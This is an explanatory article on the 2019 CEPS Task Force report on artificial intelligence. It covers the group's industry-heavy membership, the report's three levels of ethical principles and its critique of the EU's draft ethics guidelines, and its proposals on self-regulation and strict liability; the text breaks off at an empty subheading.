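# The CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and its 2019 report

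## What was the Task Force, and who took part?

The CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a discussion group of company representatives, officials and researchers that met in Brussels in 2018. Its subject was how the European Union should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and invest in it. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a policy research institute in Brussels, convened the group. One of its researchers, Andrea Renda, led the discussions and wrote them up. Renda (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made 44 recommendations, many of them addressed to people who were drafting EU policy at that moment. (CEPS is a different body from the German Centrum für Europäische Politik, which goes by the initials cep.)

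### The EU's AI agenda in 2018

In 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It opened with a reference to Mary Shelley's Frankenstein and raised the idea of giving autonomous robots rights and duties. Renda found the resolution dystopian and exaggerated, though he credits the Parliament with preparing the ground for what came next.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was more hopeful in a policy paper of 25 April 2018, the Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". It committed to raising investment to match Europe's economic weight, leaving nobody behind as work and education changed, and basing new technology on the values in the EU treaties. Stiftung Mercator's *Whither Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the investment target as at least €20 billion, public and private combined, by the end of 2020.

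To carry out the plan, the Commission appointed 52 outside experts to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group) on 14 June, as it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group had to produce ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and policy recommendations by the middle of 2019, according to the press release reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*. The group published a first version of the guidelines (the Draft Guidelines) on 18 December 2018. That month the Commission also issued a Coordinated Plan, which it had worked out with the member states. Several governments had already written national AI strategies, and the Commission wanted to keep them from diverging.

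Renda says he meant the report partly as a contribution to the Expert Group's work. He arranged his findings to match the group's two jobs, covering ethics guidelines first and then policy and investment.

### How a CEPS task force works

A CEPS task force brings paying participants together with a CEPS researcher, who organises the meetings and drafts a report. *Task Force on Asset Allocation in Europe* (2017), the guidelines for a related project on investment that CEPS ran with the European Capital Markets Institute, gives the clearest account of the rules. Under these guidelines, the chairman is an expert who steers the discussion, and the rapporteurs are staff researchers who do the research independently and write the text. Members attend in a personal capacity and may give presentations, supply data and comment on drafts. The rapporteurs draw up the recommendations, which should reflect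 the discussions, and are solely responsible for the content.

If the AI group followed the same rules, it merged two of the posts, and Renda both ran the meetings and wrote the conclusions. CEPS announced him as rapporteur, but he appears as coordinator in a notice on a Commission website and as chair in the finished report.

Renda was then a Senior Research Fellow at CEPS and head of its unit on global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. He joined CEPS in 2005 and holds a doctorate in law and economics from Rotterdam, according to CEPS (2023). The CEPS board made him Director of Research for three years from 1 November 2023, and he signed the institute's research priorities under that title in CEPS (2026).

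He also held two outside positions in 2018 that are relevant to the report. A biography from Aspen Institute Romania lists him as a member of the Expert Group, so he belonged to the body he was advising from outside. The same biography lists him as holder of the "Google Chair" for Digital Innovation at the College of Europe in Bruges, which he held from 2017 to 2020 according to L&E LAB's *Prof. Andrea Renda*. Google had a seat on the Task Force.

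Membership cost money. CEPS printed the scale in its notice for the opening meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*:

| Type of participant | Fee |
|---|---|
| Organisations outside CEPS's membership | €5,000 |
| CEPS corporate members | €1,500 |
| Small firms and industry associations | €500 |
| Civil society groups, trade unions and academics | €300 |

Non-members who decided to join CEPS could ask for a discount. CEPS still runs task forces. CEPS (2025) announced one on EU digital law, made up of "knowledgeable industry stakeholders" and supported by academics, officials and NGO representatives.

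### Four meetings

CEPS planned to complete the Task Force's work within a few months. The schedule on its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a first meeting on 18 June 2018, three more by August and a presentation of the final report in September. CEPS seems to have drawn up the schedule before the end of spring, because the programme for June still refers to the Commission's "upcoming Communication on AI", which was published eight weeks before the first meeting.

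The second meeting took place on 9 July. Its agenda is still on a Commission website, under the title *CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer of Duke University was to speak on moral AI, and Michal Pěchouček of the Czech Technical University on AI start-ups in Europe. Two ethicists, Luciano Floridi of Oxford and Virginia Dignum of Delft, were scheduled for two hours after lunch. The day was to end with 45 minutes on a draft outline of the final report. Renda therefore had a draft outline three weeks after the group began, before half of its meetings had taken place. The notice invited all members of the Expert Group to take part.

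Renda's report came out on 15 February 2019, five months late. He was still updating it that month, since he gives the number of participants in a Commission online forum as of 4 February. He mentions four meetings during 2018 and six months of work.

The meeting dates matter because much of the report critiques the Draft Guidelines, and members could only have discussed the published draft at a meeting after it appeared on Tuesday 18 December. CEPS's notices for the last two meetings give the weekday but not the date. The third was on a Monday and the fourth, according to CEPS's *4th Meeting of the Task Force Artificial Intelligence*, was on a Thursday. Unless the fourth meeting took place on 20 or 27 December, the only Thursdays left in the year and both close to Christmas, no meeting dealt with the published draft. Renda would have known the draft before it was published, as a member of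 the Expert Group, and Task Force members may have commented on his critique in writing, but it is safer to attribute the critique to him than to them.

### Members and speakers

Renda lists 39 members and 26 guest speakers in an annex. Sorted by employer, they divide as follows.

| Affiliation | Members | Guest speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 21 | 4 |
| Consultancies | 6 | 1 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 3 |
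| Luxembourg's fintech centre | 2 | 0 |
| EU officials and politicians, serving or former | 4 | 5 |
| Universities and research institutes | 2 | 13 |
| Consumer groups, trade unions, rights organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 26 |

Business and its advisers supplied 31 of the 39 members. Of these, 21 came from 15 companies: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Intel, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, Spotify, CA Technologies, the bank BBVA, the London Stock Exchange Group, Zurich Insurance, the German credit bureau Schufa, and the publishing and data company RELX, which sent three people. Sixteen of the 21 had job titles in government relations, public or EU affairs, regulatory affairs or policy, and none had an engineering post.

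The only two researchers among the members were Elif Kiesow Cortez of The Hague University of Applied Sciences and Daniel Voelsen of SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin. Voelsen is also listed as a speaker. The public side consisted of two analysts from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a public relations officer from the European Parliament and a former member of that parliament.

Half of the speakers, by contrast, were academics or researchers. Several were prominent in the field, including Floridi; Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who campaigned against autonomous weapons; Mark Nitzberg, who directed Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI; and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics while holding a chair at Padua. The annex omits some well-known people CEPS had announced, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Roberto Viola, head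 of the Commission's digital department. CEPS billed Russell in its notice for the *3rd Artificial Intelligence Task Force Meeting* and Viola for the second meeting. Either they did not come or the annex is incomplete.

Speakers gave a talk, while members, at least under the ECMI rules, saw drafts and could comment on them. So the scientists supplied much of the report's material, but the people who could comment on its wording came overwhelmingly from industry. The later section on regulation and investment discusses whether they did so.

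CEPS had said that the group would include civil society, and Renda writes in his introduction that civil society representatives presented their views. The annex does not support this, if civil society means organisations that speak for consumers, workers or citizens' rights. The fee is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since CEPS charged such groups €300, about a seventeenth of the full rate. Small organisations may have found it harder to spare staff time than money, or CEPS may have made little effort to recruit them.

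The Expert Group did have such members. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists the European consumer organisation BEUC alongside Google, IBM and SAP. AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog on automated decisions, also had a seat. CEPS itself later invited a wider range of participants, including the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, to a working party on AI and cybersecurity that started in September 2019.

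The two bodies also had at least four people in common, including Renda. Floridi belonged to the Expert Group, as his Oxford college reported in *Professor Luciano Floridi appointed to the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* (2018). So did Dignum, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). Rossi chaired the Expert Group's sub-group on the definition of AI. This overlap gave the report a direct way to reach its intended readers, but it also makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

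### Whose views are they?

On the page after the title, Renda writes that the report's views "do not necessarily represent the opinions of all the Task Force members", and he does not attribute them to any participant unless he says so in the text. He speaks in a personal capacity and does not commit CEPS to them either. His disclaimer is close to the model in ECMI's guidelines. It allows lobbyists to take part without binding their employers, and the author to write what he thinks.

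The back cover, however, says that the Task Force's "members call upon European leaders" to use AI for sustainable development, as though the 39 had signed an appeal. CEPS repeated the sentence on its website. The disclaimer is the better guide because it sets out the terms on which people took part, and nothing in the annex indicates a vote or signatures.

Renda attributes a few general views to the group. In the first part of the report, he writes that participants agreed AI could bring important progress and that the public story about it should convey hope instead of dystopian fear. Members also "largely agreed" that AI would spread gradually. He reports a consensus among the speakers that value alignment, meaning how to keep a system's goals in line with human values, was a problem for existing systems as well as future, highly autonomous ones. None of these views is a policy, and the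 report's recommendations are Renda's own unless he explicitly attributes them to the members.

### What the report took AI to be

Renda borrows the Expert Group's definition of AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. He adds that AI is always one layer in a stack that also contains sensors, data, connectivity and processors. A self-driving car, for example, needs cameras and laser sensors to detect its surroundings, maps and links to other vehicles for information its sensors can't provide, and a mechanism to steer and brake. A government that wants to promote AI therefore has to consider the whole stack.

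Renda describes all the AI then in use as "narrow". It optimised, searched, recommended, diagnosed or predicted. Nitzberg had told the group that a narrow system looks intelligent in what it does, whereas a general one would do every task as well as a person. Renda calls artificial general intelligence "a pure speculation today" and says that the experts he consulted saw no sign of it in the immediate future. CEPS had taken much the same position before the group met. In its launch text, it complained that debate kept getting stuck on extreme cases, such as machines that surpass human intelligence, and left practical questions about liability and transparency unanswered.

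Renda correctly expected progress to continue, however. Earlier waves of enthusiasm had ended in "AI winters", when results disappointed and funding dried up. He thought this time would be different because specialised chips were making up for slower improvement in ordinary processors, data had become abundant, algorithms had improved and investment was at a record high.

Renda wrote that the risks should be handled "with care, not with fear". He separated deliberate misuse from accidental harm. Misuse included forged video, more convincing phishing, cyberattacks and cheap autonomous weapons, and he called the chances of a comprehensive and effective global agreement on such dangers "tiny". Accidental harm mostly meant bias. One of his examples was a recruiting algorithm at Xerox that favoured applicants who lived near the workplace, because they tended to stay longer. Minorities tended to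 live further away because of housing prices, so the algorithm would have screened them out. Xerox reportedly caught the problem in 2012, before using the algorithm. Renda concluded that no algorithm is neutral and that somebody has to decide which biases are acceptable.

Renda's general remedy is to use AI to complement people. In his comparison, humans were better at setting goals, common sense and value judgements, while machines were better at finding patterns and at large-scale statistics. He cites cancer detection, where software cut error rates only when used together with a pathologist, and Tesla's highly automated car factory, which ran into trouble because it lacked human workers. These cases support a claim about the systems of 2018, but they are weaker evidence that the same division of labour will last. Renda limits the comparison to "today's trained AI machines".

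He briefly mentions existential risk, which many commentators feared from badly governed AI, before moving on to forged video and phishing. CEPS discussed the subject at more length in its September 2026 commentary, *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*. The commentary opens with the dispute over catastrophic risks, including systems that pursue their own goals and improve themselves, and notes that fears of losing control have grown.

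## What did the report propose for the EU's ethics guidelines?

Renda wanted the EU to sort ethical principles for AI into three levels: existing legal duties, good practice, and contributions to the EU's long-term social and environmental goals. In the first 20 of his 44 recommendations, he set out this scheme and used it to criticise the Draft Guidelines, assuming that the finished guidelines would not be binding.

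Renda began by observing that Europe already had many principles. Floridi and colleagues had compared six sets, from bodies such as the UK House of Lords and the engineers' association IEEE, and Renda put the total at 47 principles, many of them overlapping. He argued that another list would not help a developer who needed to know which products were unlawful and which merely raised questions. He proposed that the EU give the same guidance to everyone who develops, sells or deploys AI, including public administrations. The public also needed help recognising when a system broke the rules and when they could seek redress.

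### Three levels of principles

| Level | Status | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, lawful AI | Mandatory | Do no harm; protect human integrity, security and privacy; respect human dignity, including freedom from discrimination; protect agency, freedom and the democratic process |
| Level 2, responsible AI | Good practice | Complement humans; govern development responsibly, with monitoring, control and feedback; make AI transparent and explainable |
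| Level 3, sustainable AI | Aligned with EU policy goals | Do good; keep the carbon footprint low or at zero; promote inclusive growth and decent work, quality education, women's empowerment, and industry, innovation and infrastructure |

A Level 3 system also has to meet Levels 1 and 2. Most of Level 3 comes from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. Renda calls the lists preliminary, and a principle could move to another level when the law changes.

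Level 1 binds a company whether or not it endorses the guidelines. Some of its duties are explicit in legislation, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Others come from the EU treaties and are harder for companies to interpret. Renda ties this level closely to intent. Nobody may design a system to harm people or spread disinformation, but a system that causes damage is not automatically unlawful, and Facebook does not become illegal because outsiders misuse it. A platform would instead owe "enhanced diligence", meaning more care than the law expects of an ordinary person. Developers should also avoid situations in which a machine has to make a life-or-death choice, even if that means building separate roads for automated vehicles.

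Level 2 covers the human role, which people had defined in several ways. A human "in the loop" always takes part in reaching the system's output, and a human "in control" can step in and correct it. The loosest definition requires only that some person be responsible for what the system does. Renda preferred this definition as a general rule, because requiring a person at every step of an automated supply chain would defeat the purpose of automating it. He made exceptions for courts, police work and medical diagnosis, and considered a doctor in the loop essential for diagnosis.

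Renda modelled responsible governance on food safety, where inspectors check products "from farm to fork". Developers would look for bias in the original data, the way they clean it, the algorithm and the results. They would disclose what data they used, who trained the system and whether a user is talking to a machine, but could keep a proprietary algorithm secret. The GDPR already makes some explanations compulsory, which Renda describes as an island of Level 1 duties within Level 2.

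For Level 3, he suggests a few ways to judge progress. Data centres could report how much of their electricity goes to computing, and the EU could favour tools that make workers more productive over tools that replace them. He also assumes, without giving evidence, that explainable AI is more inclusive, but an explanation does not make a product cheaper or available to more people.

### A living document in four parts

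Renda proposed an online document that officials would keep up to date. Its first part would contain the three levels.

The second part would list prohibited and borderline uses of AI. The prohibited list would include lethal autonomous weapons and the full delegation of certain life-or-death decisions. Renda's example is a kidney exchange in which an algorithm matches donors with patients and no human intervenes before the decision. The borderline list would cover predictive policing, social credit scoring, facial and body recognition, content filtering and conversational bots. For each, the Commission would explain the risks and what users could lawfully do. Content filtering is on the list because platforms that fear liability tend to remove lawful posts when in doubt. Renda thought facial recognition was too useful against terrorism to discard, but he asked whether a company should be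 able to use it to judge someone's creditworthiness. He thought most uses of AI raised no special ethical problem, and he wanted the document to include examples of those too.

The third part would give advice on reducing risks. It would cover when to use techniques such as deep learning, which can be accurate but hard to explain, and how to protect personal data with encryption. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Renda also recommends building checks for bias into a company's ordinary risk management. He mentions fairness tools from Accenture and IBM, which each had a member and a speaker on the Task Force, but acknowledges that the tools do not solve every problem.

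The fourth part would tell users about their rights, with interactive material showing them what to do if, for example, a system made a questionable decision and gave them no way to ask for clarification. People could submit cases and remedies through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum, and the Commission would analyse new use cases before adding them.

### Which level applies to which use?

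Level 3 would be compulsory only in public procurement, public services, the EU's planned AI-on-demand platform, and AI used in research, innovation and investment policy. The Commission could extend it to sectors such as healthcare after a careful impact assessment. Renda thought Level 1 would suffice for most other uses. He did not make Level 2 compulsory on its own for any use, so it would stay largely voluntary in the private sector.

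If a public hospital bought a tool that looks for tumours in scans, the tool would have to reach Level 3 because this is public procurement. Its maker would have to handle patient data lawfully (Level 1), keep a doctor involved and check the training data for bias (Level 2), and show that the tool limits its energy use and supports medical staff instead of replacing them (Level 3). Unless the Commission had extended Level 3 to healthcare, a private clinic could buy a tool that met only Level 1, which would make the doctor's involvement optional even though Renda calls it essential. He also leaves open whether a Level 3 system must serve every goal on the list, including those with no obvious connection to reading scans, such as quality education.

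An online shop's recommender would need only Level 1. The shop must follow the GDPR when it profiles customers, and it may not design the system to discriminate. It does not have to fully explain its recommendations, as long as customers have explicitly consented to the use of their data and clear liability rules cover any harm.

A social credit score combines personal data from social media and other sources to rate people. It would fail Level 1, because Renda considers it too intrusive and discriminatory under EU fundamental rights. A government could not buy such a system through public procurement either, since Level 3 includes Level 1.

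### Problems with the scheme

The scheme is weakest on discrimination. Level 1 prohibits systems that discriminate by design. If a system discriminates unintentionally, Renda would keep it lawful but hold the developer, vendor or distributor liable. He wanted to preserve the incentive to innovate. This concern is reasonable, because nearly all data contains some bias and a ban on every discriminatory effect could cover almost any system that learns from data.

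But much of the harm Renda worries about is unintended. Nobody designed Xerox's recruiting algorithm, for instance, to screen out minorities. Under Level 1, the company could have used the algorithm until a rejected applicant sued, and the applicant would first have had to discover why Xerox had turned them down. Renda argues elsewhere in the report that Europe needs checks in advance because it lacks a strong litigation culture. Those checks belong to Level 2, so a private employer could skip them. EU employment law also already prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, whatever the employer intended, so a developer who relied on the Level 1 summary could underestimate what the law requires.

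Renda wrongly lists social credit scoring as a borderline use of AI, even though he writes that the EU should rule it out. His seventh recommendation makes borderline uses candidates for pilot tests or regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials before general release. He probably had related commercial practices in mind, since he mentions insurers that use social media data to treat customers differently. His rule that sandboxes must respect Level 1 would also exclude a full social credit score. It would have been clearer to prohibit the score and call the insurers' practices borderline.

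The recommendations prohibit autonomous weapons outright, but in the body of the report Renda would declare them unlawful "unless human accountability is foreseen". He considered it almost a contradiction to say that an autonomous weapon remains under human control, and found it more credible that humans remain responsible for what it does. The accountability exception could make the ban ineffective, because a government can name a responsible officer for almost any weapon.

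### The critique of the Draft Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) starts from five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. The Expert Group took them from a project by Floridi, Rossi and others, so two of the Task Force's speakers had helped to write the principles that Renda later criticised. The group used the principles to derive ten requirements, such as safety, privacy and accountability, and then a checklist for developers. It listed the requirements alphabetically to stress that all ten were equally important.

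Renda objected most to this lack of a hierarchy. A developer could not tell from the draft which failures made a product illegal and which only made it less than ideal. Some Task Force members also found the list of requirements too long and repetitive, citing, for example, the overlap between robustness and safety. This is one of the few opinions Renda attributes to members, and it indicates that some of them had commented on the draft, though not necessarily at a meeting.

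Renda thought it disproportionate to include "do good" among the core principles. The Expert Group had written that AI systems should be designed to improve individual and collective wellbeing. He argued that such a duty would exclude the overwhelming majority of existing systems, because companies build them for profit. He placed "do good" in Level 3 because profit-seeking can benefit society without being intended to. The objection is overstated, since the Expert Group counts "prosperity, value creation and wealth maximization" among the ways to improve wellbeing, so most commercial products could qualify. But a principle that nearly every product satisfies gives developers little guidance, which was Renda's broader complaint.

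The draft also gave people a right to opt out of direct and indirect decisions by AI. Renda pointed out that an indirect decision could include a doctor's use of diagnostic software or a border guard's use of a database tool. If the EU enforced the right, hospitals and agencies would have to train staff to provide every service both with and without AI, which he called massive over-regulation. If it did not, the right would be "wishful thinking". A middle course is to limit the right to decisions with serious consequences, and his proposed hierarchy would be a step towards that.

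"Design for all" required that everyone be able to use a system, regardless of age, disability or social status. Renda considered this disproportionate for professional tools, such as software for radiologists or factory engineers, though he accepted it for public services.

In many of his other comments, Renda asked for definitions. He wanted to know which forms of bias are acceptable, and whether an online shop acts unethically if it bases prices on how long a customer has been browsing. Economists often consider such price discrimination beneficial because it can give more people access to a market. He also asked whether a chatbot that changes children's accents harms them, and whether AI that nobody can explain is unlawful or only unethical. On accountability, the Expert Group had suggested that a victim of discrimination might value an explanation and an apology at least as much as money.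 Renda wanted more on compensation and how individuals could obtain redress.

Renda described the question of what happens when a system fails a requirement as the "elephant in the room". The draft guidelines did not address this, partly because the Expert Group had left regulation for its second report. Under Renda's scheme, the courts can act on failures at Level 1, and a supplier that fails Level 3 loses access to public contracts. The scheme has no penalty for a private company that ignores Level 2.

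He is not always fair to the draft. He writes that it does not mention the Sustainable Development Goals, but the Expert Group refers to them several times, including under "do good". The group had already called the guidelines a living document, so his proposal added only the online format and the public submissions. He also complains that the draft does not define a user's wellbeing, although the Expert Group leaves the definition to the user.

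### The final Guidelines

The Expert Group delivered a revised text in March 2019, after a public consultation and meetings with the member states, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The draft had received more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final Guidelines came out on 8 April.

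*EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, found that the guidelines kept much the same core as the earlier version but had a simpler framework, with more material on existing law and on conflicts between requirements. *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (Gasparotti, 2019), a paper for the German cep, describes the new structure as three components of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical and robust), four principles and seven requirements, followed by a questionnaire.

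Several changes match what Renda had asked for, but his main requests went unmet.

| Request | Draft Guidelines | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "do good" from the core principles | One of five principles | Not among the four principles, though societal and environmental wellbeing is a requirement |
| Clarify opt-out rights | Right to opt out of direct and indirect AI decisions | Emphasis on the existing right to refuse fully automated decisions with serious effects |
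| Limit design for all | Applies to systems in general | Applies particularly to consumer products |
| Give guidance on trade-offs | "No set way" to deal with them | Developers should weigh them on evidence and document the result |
| Rank the principles | Ten equally important requirements | Seven equally important requirements |
| List prohibited uses | A list of "critical concerns" | A list of "critical concerns" |
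| Say what follows from a failure | No consequence | No consequence beyond existing law |

Renda could press for these changes as a member of the Expert Group, which lists him in the draft. The group published the draft without committing individual members to every point, so he was free to criticise it in public.

The matches do not prove that he had an effect. There were 51 other members, and any of the commenters could have made the same objections. Gasparotti estimates that industry accounted for 42% of the group, and companies had obvious reasons to oppose a duty to do good or a duty to design every product for everyone. The Expert Group adopted neither his three levels nor his four-part structure, which would have been better evidence of influence because they were more distinctive. The closest resemblance is the word "lawful", his name for Level 1, which became a separate component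 in the final version. But he wanted the guidelines to spell out what the law required, whereas the Expert Group assumed that developers would comply with the law and concentrated on ethics and robustness.

### The dispute over "red lines"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and a member of the Expert Group, attacked the final Guidelines on the day they appeared. In an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, "Ethics washing made in Europe", he called them lukewarm and deliberately vague. By "ethics washing" he meant holding ethical debates to look responsible and put off binding law. By his count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He had worked with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the group's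 chair asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well.

The December draft is consistent with his account. It does not contain the phrase "red lines", and in it the Expert Group admits that members could not agree on how serious the "critical concerns" were. Its one flat prohibition was that governments should never systematically score citizens, but in the final version the group allowed scoring that was clearly justified, proportionate and fair. Renda generally favoured light regulation, but he had asked for a list of prohibited uses, so on this question he was closer to Metzinger than to the final text.

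Against this charge, the Expert Group had written in the draft that its guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. The European Commission reported that stakeholders had, overall, welcomed the practical nature of the guidance, but this does not address what the group had left out. Metzinger himself conceded that the Guidelines were the best available in the world. The Expert Group's second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, so at least one of his red lines became advice to lawmakers.

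## What did it advise on regulation, liability and investment?

Renda advised the EU to keep its ethics guidelines voluntary at first and rely on existing laws. He was stricter on liability. He wanted companies to compensate people harmed by AI even if nobody could show that the companies had been careless. On investment, he thought Europe should concentrate on sectors where it had a chance of leading. These proposals make up most of recommendations 21 to 44.

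Renda attributes positions to the Task Force more often here than in his chapters on ethics. Sometimes he is definite, reporting "general agreement" or writing that the group "converged" on a policy. Elsewhere "the CEPS Task Force" may mean the report, since he also uses the name for his own four-part plan for the guidelines.

### Monitored self-regulation

Renda had complained that the Expert Group did not say what happens when a system fails a requirement. He listed seven ways to give the guidelines force. The strictest was to make some principles binding, so that a court would need proof only of the practice, not its effects. The EU could also presume that a system was unlawful if it failed certain principles, require impact assessments in problematic sectors, create an "EU AI mark", reserve some public contracts for systems that reached Level 2 or 3, or share the work of regulation with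 industry. The lightest was to leave compliance to companies and encourage it.

He chose the reserved contracts, at Level 3, and "monitored self-regulation" for most other uses. It would work as follows:

1. The EU publishes its guidelines, and companies apply them voluntarily. Level 1 stays compulsory, as do the GDPR and other broad laws such as the EU's directive on network security.
2. The Commission examines the AI services that Europeans already use and how these are likely to develop. It promotes the guidelines through the European AI Alliance and the member states.
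3. It monitors the market to see whether the guidelines are having the intended effect.
4. If they are not, it considers stronger measures, such as co-regulation.

In co-regulation, private bodies do part of the regulatory work, with a legal backstop. Renda describes two forms. In one, legislators set principles, let online platforms design algorithms that satisfy them, and require reports. In the other, authorities set measurable outcomes and check the results.

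Renda thought that requiring companies to follow the guidelines in full would burden them disproportionately, because he saw no significant ethical problem in most AI applications. He also worried that a rule adopted too early would be hard to reverse.

Renda's scheme leaves Level 2 voluntary for private companies, and the threat of co-regulation is the main pressure on them to follow it. But a single careless company has little to fear, because the Commission would act only if the market as a whole fell short. Renda doesn't say how many companies may ignore the guidelines, or for how long, before the Commission steps in. He asks for regular reviews and for companies to supply data, but sets no indicator or deadline, so the Commission could go on monitoring indefinitely.

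### Certification, standards and "the new GDPR"

Renda saw a case for certification because buyers often can't tell whether an AI system respects ethical principles, even after using it. Economists call this a credence quality, and a reliable label can supply the missing information.

Still, Renda writes that the Task Force did not find sufficient grounds for public certification or mandatory standards. One worry was lock-in. If the EU fixes a standard while a technology is young, developers build their products around it, and switching to a better method later becomes expensive. Private schemes were also emerging. Consultancies and technology companies offered their own certification, and the standards bodies IEEE and ISO were working on standards. Renda says that five companies with seats on the Task Force (SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Google, Telefónica and IBM) were willing to go beyond existing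 principles, and that some had promised to work only with suppliers that followed the guidelines.

Finally, nobody knew how the market would develop. Small firms might buy pre-trained algorithms from IT companies and consultancies, which could do the ethical checks more cheaply.

Lock-in is a reasonable objection to mandatory technical standards, but private standards can also lock an industry in, and the public has less say in choosing them. Self-certification does little for a buyer who distrusts the seller. If a few suppliers came to provide most systems, certifying them would become easier. Renda does not rule out certification permanently. He mentions a label for algorithms that public authorities or NGOs have checked, and his nineteenth recommendation allows the guidelines to develop into EU standards.

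Renda reports that members found the idea of making AI "the new GDPR" far from compelling. Some people in Brussels wanted the EU to bind every company that operated in its market, and expected the size of that market to spread its rules abroad. The GDPR had applied for less than nine months when the report came out, so it was too early to call it a global standard or measure its effect on European companies. Renda thought it more useful to explain to developers how AI could comply with the GDPR. The GDPR's short record is a good argument for waiting, but it gives no reason to expect that voluntary rules would work better.

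### Risk and experiments

The advice was risk-based. Obligations depended on how people used a system, so one used in a hospital would face stricter requirements than an online shop's recommender. Renda did not propose a general AI law with classes of risk, like the AI Act that the EU later adopted.

Renda also wanted more risk analysis in law-making. The Commission should use foresight when it defines a problem, and ask what could make a policy fail, such as poor compliance or technology that outpaces the rules. It should consider fundamental rights and the Sustainable Development Goals alongside cost-benefit analysis. Before adding duties for AI, it should check whether sectoral law already covers the issue. Banks and insurers, for example, already had extensive disclosure duties. He called this review a "tech REFIT", after the Commission's REFIT programme for simplifying existing law.

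Regulatory sandboxes would provide evidence about new products and business models without heavy paperwork for companies. In an "innovation deal", a developer could challenge an existing rule by showing that another business model protected users at least as well. Renda also suggested testing new machinery in realistic settings where robots interact with people.

Renda's twenty-fifth recommendation is less permissive than the rest. He says that AI products with potential ethical problems should prove their value in protecting users "before being admitted to the market". Read literally, this would require a form of advance approval, which is hard to reconcile with self-regulation. He does not explain who would select the products or judge the results.

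He also does not settle whether Europe needs a regulator for AI. In the introduction to his fifth chapter, he promises to discuss proposals for an agency in section 5.5, but that section covers the Commission's Coordinated Plan, and the discussion does not appear elsewhere. A footnote mentions the legal scholar Andrew Tutt's proposal for an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and recommendation 27 refers in passing to "a dedicated new agency". The introduction probably follows an earlier outline, since it also lists sector-specific policies as the subject of section 5.4, which is about research and education.

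### Who pays when AI causes harm?

In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed a woman crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona. Renda uses the case to show how hard it can be to establish fault. A sensor, a camera, the car's mechanics or Uber's software might have failed. Uber had deactivated the emergency braking. The safety driver may have been watching a television show, but she may also have had too little training. The victim was reportedly under the influence of drugs and alcohol.

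If liability depends on fault, the victim's family has to work through these possibilities and prove that somebody was careless. Renda therefore preferred strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. He drew on two tests from the economics of law for deciding who should pay: who could have prevented the failure most cheaply, and who can most easily insure against it.

Strict liability can be absolute or relative. Under an absolute rule, a company pays whenever its system caused the damage. A relative rule allows exceptions, such as harm that was unforeseeable when the product went on sale, or events beyond the company's control after it had taken all reasonable precautions. Renda recommended relative strict liability, particularly for products sold to consumers. Businesses usually settle liability between themselves by contract.

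Renda illustrates the claim process with a self-driving car whose lidar, a laser sensor, causes an accident. The injured person claims compensation from the car's operator, such as Waymo or Uber. The operator pays, then seeks some or all of the money from the sensor maker. The victim deals with one company and doesn't have to find out which component failed. Where algorithms from several companies interact and cause damage, as in a "flash crash", some legal systems make each company liable to the victim for the full amount and let it recover a share from the others. Renda leaves it to the Commission to decide whether to adopt these arrangements for AI.

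This approach also helps explain why he preferred a "human responsible" to a "human in the loop". Even when nobody supervised a decision, the law can identify someone who must compensate the victim. That would usually be a company.

Users would have duties as well. Under contributory negligence, someone who used a system carelessly would receive less compensation, so both sides would have reason to take care. Renda added that companies must explain how to use their products, because people who misused them by mistake could otherwise lose their protection.

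He also wanted companies that develop, sell or integrate AI to check that they could afford potential claims. Those that could not should buy insurance or abandon that use of AI. If insurance proved too expensive for small firms, the EU could make it compulsory and subsidise it. The UK had passed a law in 2018 under which insurers compensate most people injured by automated vehicles and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Renda expected such insurers to push AI suppliers towards certification, because the insurers could not keep checking every vehicle's software.

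#### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Renda compared several ways in which the law could classify an AI system.

| AI treated as | Who would answer for the harm |
|---|---|
| Part of a person | The person, if negligent or acting intentionally |
| An object | The owner or user, whom the law may presume negligent, or the manufacturer |
| A service | The provider, under its contract or under liability law extended to services |
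| An animal | The keeper, under strict liability if the animal is dangerous |
| A slave, as in Roman law | The owner |
| An employee with legal personhood | The owner, though the system itself might also have to pay |

The European Parliament had also raised the possibility of treating robots as legal persons with no owner. Renda considered any form of personhood premature at best, and it would leave victims unsure who would compensate them. He did not choose one of the other categories for all AI.

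#### Strict liability under existing law

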